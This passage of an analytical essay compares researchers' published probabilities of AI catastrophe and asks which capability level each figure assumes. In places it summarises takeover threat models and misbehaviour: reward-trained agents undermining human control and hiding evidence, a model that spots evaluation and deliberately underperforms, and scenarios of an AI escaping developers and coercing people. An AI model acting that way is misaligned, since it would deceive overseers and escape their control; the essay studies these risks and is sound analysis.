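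The assumed capability level seems to rise partway through the argument. A technical plateau is ruled out once AI becomes capable enough to threaten humanity, and millions of human-level systems would meet that condition. But when Cappelen and his co-authors turn to alignment and oversight, they describe AI that has become "arbitrarily capable", and they object to oversight because arbitrarily powerful systems need arbitrarily reliable safety measures. That leaves out the possibility that AI becomes dangerous and then stops improving. People wouldn't need perfect safeguards to contain human-level systems, even in large numbers. A forecaster who estimates *t* with human-level systems in mind and *o* with a superintelligence in mind will multiply probabilities for different stages, and will probably get too high a figure for doom.

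One of their routes to a ban, a large accident that might persuade humanity to stop, has the problem that Carlsmith raised with Aschenbrenner. They suggest that if AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban it permanently. That AI would have to be capable of killing billions of people but not everyone. They note that smaller accidents are more likely but less likely to lead to a ban.

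A probability of doom from this method isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. The philosophers consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070, so their estimate allows far more time for systems much stronger than the first dangerous ones to appear. Their definition of doom includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It is narrower than Carlsmith's in one respect, because it excludes a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would count that world as disempowerment if people had lost control permanently and against their will, and he thinks such an outcome would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

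## Probabilities stated by individual researchers

Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, who had set premises to assign probabilities to, most researchers who put a probability on catastrophe give a single number in an interview or social-media post without explaining how they reached it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is the clearest exception. In an April 2023 blog post on his views about "doom", he divided the risk of AI takeover between the systems that people build and the smarter systems that those systems then build.

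### Christiano's split

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures next to a flow diagram of them.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
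| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other mistakes |

Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, which is close to HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. The 15% includes any takeover that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. His first stage therefore covers a wide range, from the first system that could seize power to machines that can do nearly all intellectual work.

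About two thirds of his takeover risk comes from that first stage. The 7% covers only worlds in which the human-built systems have not taken over, so the chance of a later takeover in those worlds is 7 in 85, or about 8%. He is more like A than B, the two invented forecasters described earlier, because A expects most of the trouble early.

The two stages are close together in time. A reader asked whether a takeover "further down the line" had to happen within ten years of powerful AI, and Christiano replied that almost all of the probability falls within those ten years, though his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. He also divides the systems by who builds them, which corresponds only roughly to their capability. It's unclear where a system belongs if people and AI design it together, and the clause about cognitive labour settles this only for systems built before human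 work is obsolete.

The split covers 22 of the 46 percentage points in the last row. The other 24 cover outcomes such as a more destructive war, a permanent dystopia or hasty, unwise commitments. Christiano links these to a period of rapid change rather than to any particular system, so more than half of his total is not tied to a capability stage.

All the figures assume that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. In replies to comments, Christiano guessed that if nobody ever made any effort to do so, human-built systems would have about a 50% chance of taking over, and eventual takeover would be 80–90% likely. Those answers imply that, without effort, humanity would have a 60–80% chance of losing control later if it survived the first stage, compared with 8% with effort. Prevention therefore reduces the risk more at the later stage than at the earlier one, where it lowers it from 50%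 to 15%. That would make sense if well-behaved early systems helped people to check their successors. However, Christiano doubts that "no effort" is a fully coherent scenario, so the sizes of these reductions mean little.

He asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another. Only the 15% has much to do with his own research, and he doesn't recommend deferring even to that figure. The split is best read as his rough belief that the first stage is more dangerous.

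### Wildeford's seven outcomes

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who was then co-head of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, divided up the future by outcome. In 2023 he gave these probabilities for the state of the world at the end of 2100:

| State of the world | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, with no explosive growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI, acting on its own initiative, controls the world | 9% |
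| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as mass abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone set up by misusing AI | 4% |
| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% |
| Everyone is dead for another reason, including other AI scenarios | 2% |

A rogue AI accounts for 10 percentage points, nine of which cover outcomes in which it hasn't killed everyone. Wildeford also estimated that if "minimal menace" AI exists by 2070, there is a 28% chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years that could be attributed to "that AI system". He took the term from the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire and used it for AI that can cause such a catastrophe autonomously.

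Read literally, this is one of the few estimates in which the system described in the condition is also the one that fails. But a century is a very long time for one AI system to stay in use, so he may well have meant that kind of AI, including its successors. "Minimal menace" is also a threshold defined by danger, like the "extremely powerful" AI of Cappelen and his co-authors, and it could correspond to quite different levels of ability.

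Wildeford gave minimal menace AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2054, and he gave a 73% chance that the world in 2100 would look broadly like it did in 2023. These probabilities add up to 123%, so the two outcomes must overlap by at least 23 percentage points. His estimates therefore imply at least a 23% chance that, by 2100, AI capable of ending humanity will have existed for more than 45 years and life will go on much as before.

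Forecasters also disagree about how often a takeover is deadly. Half of Christiano's 22% probability of takeover comes from scenarios in which most people die within ten years of powerful AI, while a tenth of Wildeford's 10% comes from scenarios in which everyone dies. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that a researcher on the alignment team of a major AI company gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment. Readers therefore can't infer someone's probability of takeover from their probability of extinction alone.

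### The statements of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no percentage. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from researchers who backed him, including one in which Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10%. Other people at or near the leading companies gave figures over the following weeks.

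| Person | Event | Probability | Deadline | Condition | System named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Ten years | None stated | None with the figure; superintelligence in the next sentence |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | About half | None | None stated | None |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | None | None stated | None |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | 70% | Three years | No regulation or slowdown | None |
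| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% and 15% | One year and three years | None; "all-things-considered" | Superintelligence, by way of automated AI research |

Hubinger was replying directly to Coxon, who had complained that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon told CNN that he was frightened by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what current models could do. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, so Hubinger's 10% is probably mostly about superintelligence. The exchange may also explain why the Los Angeles Times printed "this decade" with Hubinger's number, since that was Coxon's deadline. The same summary mentions "superhuman systems", a phrase that Coxon had used but Hubinger had not.

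Irving and Nanda gave their figures in video interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, called his own figure "ridiculously high". Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative. Smartmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are overrepresented, and that it had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. One of the 12 interviewees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, because an AI company pays her.

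Neither Irving nor Nanda specified a date or a system for his figure, but both have made other statements that suggest what they assumed. In an interview recorded in June 2026 with the podcast host Tom Reed (2026), Irving said he expected a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so he would presumably place much of his 50% risk after that shift. Nanda had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report and multiplied probabilities for its premises to get 9% by 2070. That estimate was for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which people might survive, while his later figure of "at least 10%" was for extinction from any kind of AI. He could therefore have become much more worried between the two estimates, even though the numbers are similar.

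Some figures that circulated at the same time are even vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction next to the 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for things going "really, really badly". That phrase could describe many futures in which most people are alive. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful than most and wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

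A month earlier, Alex Turner had given 25%. Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, writes that Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, and the two men discussed whether misuse or misalignment was the main danger. If misuse makes up much of Turner's 25%, he is probably worried about weaker systems than Hubinger is.

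### Christiano in 2026

Christiano's figures are the only ones in the table that come with a description of how the catastrophe would happen. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he wrote that there was now a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put that risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three.

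Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better training methods would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find still better methods. Christiano thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, although he calls the evidence very uncertain. In that case, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so, and he believes the result would be superintelligence. He guesses that full automation could be several months or several years away.

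Companies also train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach them to undermine human control and hide the evidence. An intelligence explosion would make this problem harder to fix and the consequences of failure worse. If people build superintelligence with alignment no better than today's, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

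This last statement is conditional on superintelligence and gives no number. The 4% and 15% are unconditional, and the sentence that contains them doesn't specify a system. Together, they can be used to estimate the chance, which he didn't publish, that superintelligence without more robust alignment arrives within three years. If the whole 15% comes from such a system, that chance must be at least 15%. If "I expect" also means more than 50%, and the loss of control would follow quickly, the chance must be below 30%, because half of 30% is 15%. So he seems to think it more likely than not that nobody will build an unsafe superintelligence by late 2029, and that people would probably lose control of one if somebody did.

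Christiano also gave 15% in 2023, but that figure was for takeover by the systems humans build, with no calendar deadline. In the 2026 route, automated researchers build the system that people lose control of. In 2023 he might have counted that route under the other 7% of his 22% total, or under the 15% if human cognitive work outside AI research was still worth something. Either way, he now sees a 15% chance of disaster in three years, compared with 22% over a much longer period in his 2023 estimate.

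News coverage mostly reported only half of this. Axios quoted the sentence about superintelligence without the percentages. A summary line in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, mentioned the "meaningful risk" and the "very near term" but omitted the acceleration that was supposed to cause the risk. Someone reading only that line could reasonably think Christiano was afraid of chatbots already on sale.

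### How 70% lost its condition

The highest figure in the table is the easiest to misquote because it is conditional. Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, wrote that the danger of extinction in the next few years was very high unless governments regulated AI effectively or the big companies slowed down together. Asked for a percentage, he said 70% within three years if neither happened. He added that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible.

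The text of *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a report by the Indian news channel Aaj Tak, includes all of this and a warning that the figure is conditional. The headline omits the condition and combines the question of whether the human world could end in three years with an OpenAI researcher's 70% estimate of the danger.

How much difference that makes depends on two numbers Williams didn't give. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance of effective regulation or a slowdown, and that either would reduce the three-year risk to 5%. His overall probability is then

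0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%,

which is less than half of the figure in the headline. The condition also says something about capability. A 70% risk "without a slowdown" is a risk from the strongest systems that companies could build by 2029 at full speed, and a slowdown would mean that weaker systems were the best available when the three years ended.

Headlines can include the condition attached to a probability. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, needs only one sentence to say that the computer scientist David Krueger believes extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes Christiano as saying in a 2023 podcast interview that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of a takeover that left many or most humans dead, but the Futurism headline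 kept only the top of that range.

### What a deadline implies about the stage

Forecasters would disagree about which systems will exist during Hubinger's "next decade". Someone who expects superintelligence in three years expects it to be present for seven of the ten years, while someone who expects it in thirty years doesn't expect it in that decade at all. If the second person also says 10%, they must either fear much weaker systems or be allowing for the chance that they are badly wrong about the date.

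The risk from superintelligence by a given date can't be higher than the chance that superintelligence exists by that date. If a forecaster's total is *P* and they give superintelligence a chance *q* of arriving in time, at least *P* − *q* must come from weaker systems. If the total is 10% and the chance of arrival is 4%, weaker systems must account for at least 6 percentage points. If the chance of arrival is 60%, this limit doesn't help, because superintelligence could account for all 10 points or none of them.

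In 2023, Wildeford gave minimal menace AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2035 and a 20% chance before 2041. Linear interpolation gives about 9% by September 2036. Someone who still held those estimates couldn't agree with Hubinger's "more than 10%" for extinction by a rogue AI, even if they were certain that minimal menace AI would kill everyone on the day it was switched on. Hubinger must either expect dangerous systems sooner than Wildeford did or be counting cases where people use AI to kill.

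The limit is strictest for Williams. His 70% estimate is coherent only if AI capable of causing human extinction has at least a 70% chance of existing by 2029 without regulation or a slowdown. That is a strong claim about timing, but it doesn't specify the capability stage he assumes. He could think that superintelligence is nearly certain by then, or that AI only slightly more capable than the systems of 2026 would be enough.

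Christiano's estimates for his two deadlines imply a rising risk. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, but he says 15%, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years. A rising risk is what one would expect from a forecaster who fears a system that doesn't exist yet, although the difference is slight given how rough these numbers are.

Longer deadlines are less useful because they cover more generations of AI. On the podcast Doom Debates, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A reader commenting on Christiano's 2023 post gave a similar figure for extinction by 2050, 10%, but put doom overall at 60%. In a survey that asked only about extinction by 2050, the two would appear to agree, even though extinction before that date makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total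 risk and one sixth of the reader's. The rest of the reader's 60% could come from later, stronger systems or from futures in which AI has taken over but people are still alive, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

A deadline counted from a capability is a better guide to the capability stage a probability assumes than a calendar date is. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of AI. He distinguished extinction within a year of something like human-level AI from extinction within a million years. For the first, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*. The range is so wide that it's hardly an estimate, but the one-year deadline is useful because it limits the probability to human-level systems and whatever they can become within a year.

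Christiano's window of ten years after powerful AI leaves time for many more successor systems than Legg's one-year window. In the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. If the takeover came at the end of that period, a ten-year window would include it and Legg's would exclude it, even though the events would be the same.

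### Low figures

A researcher can give a low probability of catastrophe because they doubt that highly capable AI will ever exist, or because they doubt that it would be dangerous. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, David Wallace mostly doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, while David Thorstad doubted that they would disempower anyone.

The best-known low figure is from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. JLW Newsletter (2026) lists his probability as less than 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as about 20%, and quotes LeCun as saying that an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out. Doubt that AI will reach a dangerous stage could hardly explain so low a number by itself. If LeCun thought catastrophe had even a 10% chance once AI reached that stage, he would have to put the chance of ever reaching it below one in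 a thousand. It seems more likely that he thinks very capable AI would be safe, or that he uses "less than 0.01%" to mean "no".

The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times also mostly doubt the danger. They argue that companies test and monitor AI well enough for people to fix problems as they come up, and that even the strongest future AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which would make the worst attempts to do harm easy to stop. The second argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which might be good at persuading or paying people to do the building, but it gives a reason to think that the first capable systems would fail if they tried to take over.

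In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives no probability, but he calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He doubts that self-sustaining self-improvement will arrive, though he grants that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks none of this comes close to a process that keeps going, and speeds up, without people.

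He compares AI to chemists' seventy-year effort to make self-replicating life from simple chemicals. They can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He expects AI to have the same trouble, particularly because the big advances in science came from new concepts, and he sees no way to write down a training objective for inventing calculus or quantum mechanics.

One weakness of the comparison is that chemists working on the origin of life have to start a process from nothing, while AI companies already have a working research process and are gradually replacing the people in it. Christiano's route also doesn't obviously need a new calculus. It needs automated researchers to find more improvements of the sort that human researchers have been finding since the last big change in design. Klainerman would probably answer that those improvements will run out without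 new ideas. Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain and can't rule that out.

If Klainerman is right, most of the risk that Christiano described in 2026 disappears, and so does much of what frightens Coxon. Krueger's worry would remain, because it doesn't depend on an AI improving itself. He told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and that they hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

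Lists of published estimates tend to group both kinds of sceptic together. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by how hard they think AI is to control, from "tractable", where external control is enough, to "near-certain", where alignment is unsolvable. It warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary between the estimates, but doesn't mention that the AI's capability also varies. Wallace would be hard to place on that scale, because his low total doesn't mean he thinks APS systems would be easy to control.

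## Probabilities given in books

Books usually have more room than social-media posts to explain what a probability refers to. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI and explains roughly where the figure comes from. William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, gives a much lower figure in an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give no figure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but theirs is the only one of the three books whose main claim specifies which AI system would kill everyone.

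### Ord's 1 in 10

Ord estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years. His estimate is the largest entry in a table of risks that add up to about 1 in 6. He writes that he starts from the overall view of experts, who see about an even chance that, within the century, someone will develop AI agents that can outperform humans at almost every task.

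*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which Ord gives the rest of the calculation. He sees a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

Ord says the 50% matches both his own knowledge of AI and surveys of experts and the public. The match with the surveys is hard to check because it depends on which milestone he means. A 50% date of about 2120 would be later than respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey predicted for HLMI, but slightly earlier than they predicted for full automation of labour.

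He has less evidence for the 20%. His main reason is that the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful, so he can't see how anyone could be much more than 80% confident of success. He suggests a reasonable starting estimate for losing control could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, which would put the total between 2.5% and 47.5%. In the book he asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude, since each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

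The calculation leaves no risk for futures in which AI never surpasses humanity, because the futures in which it does already account for the full 10%. Ord also talks about surviving "that transition", and describes the 10% as the chance that people lose control during it. He therefore seems to assume that the system that surpasses humanity is also the one that fails, although a century leaves plenty of time for a later system to fail instead.

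It is less clear how capable that system is. An AI that outperforms humans at almost every task is close to HLMI, while one "more intelligent than humanity" could be smarter than everyone put together, which would make it a superintelligence. In the interview Ord also calls it "smarter than human AGI".

Ord's takeover story requires much less capability. An AI spreads to millions of unsecured computers and pays, threatens or tempts people into acting for it in the physical world. It builds a huge criminal underworld, until it is as powerful as a nation state and almost impossible to eradicate. Ord points out that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and gained control of a large share of the world's military power by manipulating other people. He stresses that the AI in the story uses only abilities that humans have already shown.

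This makes the story more persuasive, since a sceptic doesn't have to believe in superhuman powers. But if human-level abilities are enough, an AI that never surpasses humanity could also take over, and Ord's calculation leaves that risk out. Suppose that in the half of futures without smarter-than-human AI, there is a 40% chance of human-level agents, and a 5% chance that they take over if they exist. That adds

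0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1 percentage point.

Someone who thought human-level agents were as dangerous as Ord's smarter ones would use 20% instead of 5% and add 4 points.

The story and the calculation are more consistent with each other if the AI is only as good as a person at each task but runs as millions of fast copies, which together might count as more intelligent than humanity. The failing system would then be much weaker than a superintelligence at any single task.

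Ord thinks such an AI might keep people alive because they are interesting. He would still call that an existential catastrophe, because humanity's future would depend on the AI's goals. He also mentions two other threats, a gradual slide into a future controlled by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. He doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

### What Ord has said since

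In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his main estimates had "moved that far". He saw no clear direction of change for AI. He thought racing between companies had made things worse, government interest had made them better, and the shift to language models had had mixed effects.

Ord based the book's scenario on agents, and when he wrote it the leading systems were agents trained to win games such as Go. Language models aren't inherently agents, so he said the scenario doesn't directly apply to them. They also learn from text written by people, which quickly brings their abilities to the human level but may not take them further. A plateau at that level would give people more time between the first human-level systems and superintelligence, and Ord suggested that AGI without goals of its own might help them make later agents safe.

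He was less reassuring by November 2025, when he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" in the podcast interview *Toby Ord* (2025). Companies had gone back to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, and this had made language models more like agents again. He described tests in which a model detected that it was being assessed and deliberately did badly, because it had read that doing too well would stop its release.

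Ord now distinguishes four scenarios: AI takeover, a person seizing power with AI's help, AI advice that lets someone cause extinction, and gradual disempowerment. He doesn't know which is the most dangerous. The scenarios require different levels of capability, and an AI that advises a terrorist on making a virus needn't have goals of its own.

In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He places this level of capability "somewhere towards superintelligence". Forecasting tournaments use an economic definition instead.

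In 2020 he gave even odds of smarter-than-human AI within a hundred years, and in 2026 he gave even odds of transformative AI within about twelve. If both estimates refer to the same kind of system and he still sees a 20% chance of losing control of it, his total risk estimate would rise. For example, a 90% chance of arrival by 2120 would make it 18%. But he may have revised the 20%, and the two kinds of system may differ.

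Ord gives a reason to separate them. He thinks an AI could become superintelligent inside a data centre but, like a brilliant graduate applying for entry-level jobs, still lack the experience of a chief executive or a senior journalist. He guesses that reaching that level would take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Such an AI could meet the condition he set in 2020 long before it was able to take over the world, so the danger would begin some time after superintelligence arrived.

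### MacAskill's 3% and Lifland's 35%

In his endnote, MacAskill puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3% this century. According to Wiblin and colleagues, he had earlier put existential risk this century below 1%. He may have become more worried, but he doesn't regard every takeover as a catastrophe. In the book he argues that AI agents would carry on civilisation after a takeover, and that it is an open question how good or bad their civilisation would be.

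The takeover discussion in *What We Owe the Future* is about AGI, which MacAskill describes roughly as AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can and do them at least as well. His 3% isn't tied to that level of capability. It could include a takeover by the first AGI or by a superintelligence built decades later, and he doesn't divide it between them.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, also reviewed MacAskill's book and tried to work out what MacAskill assumed in giving the 3%. In the same endnote, MacAskill gives a 30% chance that economic growth will become faster than exponential this century. Lifland assumes that almost all of that 30% depends on transformative AI, so he adds the 3% for takeover and infers that MacAskill gives such AI about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100. If he is right, MacAskill's probability of an AI takeover given transformative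 AI is about 9%.

Lifland is 90% confident that MacAskill's 3% is too low. His own figure is 35% by 2100, mostly based on Carlsmith's six premises with the later deadline:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 35%.

He had given 30% for 2070 as a reviewer of the report, so the extra thirty years add surprisingly little. He calls the question very tough and says he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. (The combined 25% from Samotsvety, which he published soon afterwards, answered questions that his review had raised.)

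Lifland's estimate takes APS systems as the minimum, but his reasons are mostly about more capable systems. He thinks alignment is hard because people would have to control agents much more capable than themselves, and he likes the comparison with a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. Even if developers are very careful at first, he expects the systems to become smarter and more numerous until serious failures feel inevitable. His biggest hope is that AI below the APS level will automate some of the research on aligning its successors. This suggests that he places much of his 35% on later systems, though he doesn't say how much.

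Lifland's total is almost twelve times MacAskill's, and the difference comes more from what they expect after the AI arrives than from when they expect it to arrive. Lifland gives APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2100, and says his probability for transformative AI is much the same. If MacAskill accepted that 80% but kept his implied 9% for catastrophe after arrival, his total would rise only to about 7%. If he kept his 33% for arrival but accepted Lifland's 44% for catastrophe afterward, it would rise to about 14%.

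MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about what leads to a takeover. MacAskill writes that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers, while little of Lifland's 35% depends on such a war. A government at war might well give power to an AI before anyone had made it reliable, so MacAskill could have weaker systems in mind than Lifland, but the endnote isn't detailed enough to establish this.

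### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They use "superintelligence" in roughly the usual sense. They give no percentage, but they write as people who are nearly certain.

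| | System assumed | Chance of arrival | Catastrophe or takeover if it arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI more intelligent than humanity | 50% in a hundred years | 20% | 10% |
| MacAskill, as Lifland reads him | Transformative AI | 33% this century | 9% | 3% |
| Lifland | APS systems | 80% by 2100 | 44% | 35% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with methods like today's | Not given | Close to 100% | Not given |

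Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if superintelligence is built, it would cause a catastrophe. They set no deadline, and their claim doesn't cover weaker AI or a superintelligence built by some new and much better understood method. They compare their position to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is easy even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

A reader who wants an unconditional probability therefore has to choose a deadline and supply the missing numbers. Write *s* for the chance that someone builds a superintelligence in time, *m* for the chance that they use methods like today's, *d* for the chance that everyone then dies, and *w* for the chance that AI causes extinction in any other way. The total is

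*P* = *s* × *m* × *d* + *w*.

A reader who sets *s* at 50%, *m* at 90% and *d* at 95% gets a risk of about 43% before adding *w*. Another reader, who expects governments to ban superintelligence, might lower *s* to 10%, which gives about 9%. Both agree completely with the book's central claim. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for such a ban, and if they succeeded, the probability of extinction would fall greatly but their claim would be no less true.

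Soares's estimate of above 77%, from his review of Carlsmith's report, is no substitute for a probability from the book. He gave it four years before the book came out, and it concerns a catastrophe by 2070 from any APS system.

In the story in the middle of the book, a fictional AI called Sable escapes from its developers before it becomes a superintelligence. If the escape makes the outcome irreversible, the failure comes at an earlier stage than the one in the title claim. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Ord, make a takeover easier to believe by showing how a weaker system could begin one, so it is unclear how much risk they would put in *w*.

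Critics have mostly attacked the step from present AI to superintelligence. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in her review that the case for humanity having only one chance depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book doesn't adequately defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system before they build the next.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AI that is too weak to kill everyone from AI that could. Developers can test their methods only on the weak kind, and those methods then have to work the first time on the dangerous kind, like a space probe that engineers can't repair after launch. They think this is true however slowly AI improves.

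They are right that there has to be a first time, but the earlier practice could still be useful. How useful depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one. If the difference is small, Collier's objection is strong. But if the dangerous system is the first that can tell it would win, even a small increase in capability could change its behaviour completely.

Ord's views since 2024 partly support Collier's side. Ord noted that Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass through the human range quickly, but that language models might level off there. He also told Wiblin that an intelligence explosion caused by AI improving itself is credible but probably won't happen. The case for a plateau had weakened by then because, as Ord said in 2025, reinforcement learning was helping models pass the human level in coding and mathematics.

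### An AI entry beside asteroids

Ord's 1 in 10 often reaches readers as one row of a table. *Critical review of The Precipice* notes that AI supplies about ten of the roughly 17 percentage points in his total. These are some of the rows, with the main basis for each:

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Counts of objects near Earth and the record of past impacts |
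| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Humanity's long survival, adjusted for modern travel and medicine |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | A 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that it ends humanity's potential |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement about laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and terrorists |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | A 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI and a 20% chance of losing control to it |

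Ord estimates natural risk from the fact that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 540 million. He concludes that the total natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 a century. The same argument is much weaker for newer dangers. The record since the Industrial Revolution covers only a couple of centuries, which Ord says is compatible with a risk of 50% a century, and there is no record for smarter-than-human AI.

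Wiblin and colleagues asked whether AI gets the largest number partly because of this lack of precedent. Ord agreed that the two are strongly connected, because a long record is what shows that a risk is low. He described his AI figure as an average over a broad range of possible risks, and said that a little new evidence could change the large, uncertain figures the most. Assuming the risks are independent, the total rises from 17% to about 35% if his AI estimate is three times too low, and falls to about 11% if it is three times too high. The same error in the asteroid estimate would not visibly change the total.

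The rows also differ in how precisely they describe the danger. Astronomers can give a probability for asteroids above a certain diameter, and an asteroid of that size will be as dangerous in 2090 as it is now. The AI row has no comparable measure, and the danger in any given year depends on which systems people have built by then. This makes the AI row much harder to convert into a yearly risk.

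A table may also count some of the risk from weaker AI in other rows. In 2024 Ord discussed language models that help people engineer viruses as a pandemic risk, not an AI risk. If AI's help accounted for half of the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, moving that half to the AI row would raise it from 10% to about 11.7% and leave the total almost unchanged. The extra 1.7 percentage points could come from systems that only answer questions, which are far less capable than the system in Ord's calculation.

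## What goes wrong when the estimates are compared or averaged

Ord's 10%, the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% and Samotsvety's 25% are probabilities of different things. Comparing or averaging them can therefore mislead, even if every forecaster answered carefully.

### Comparing answers to different questions

When Samotsvety published its 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100, a reader asked why it was ten times the Metaculus figure of 2–2.5%, and whether one group was better or more biased. Samotsvety's estimate is also almost twelve times the 2.13% that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100.

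But Samotsvety's question was about misaligned AI taking control, whether or not anyone dies, and assumed no catastrophe before APS systems exist. The tournament's question covered AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, including cases where people use AI to kill.

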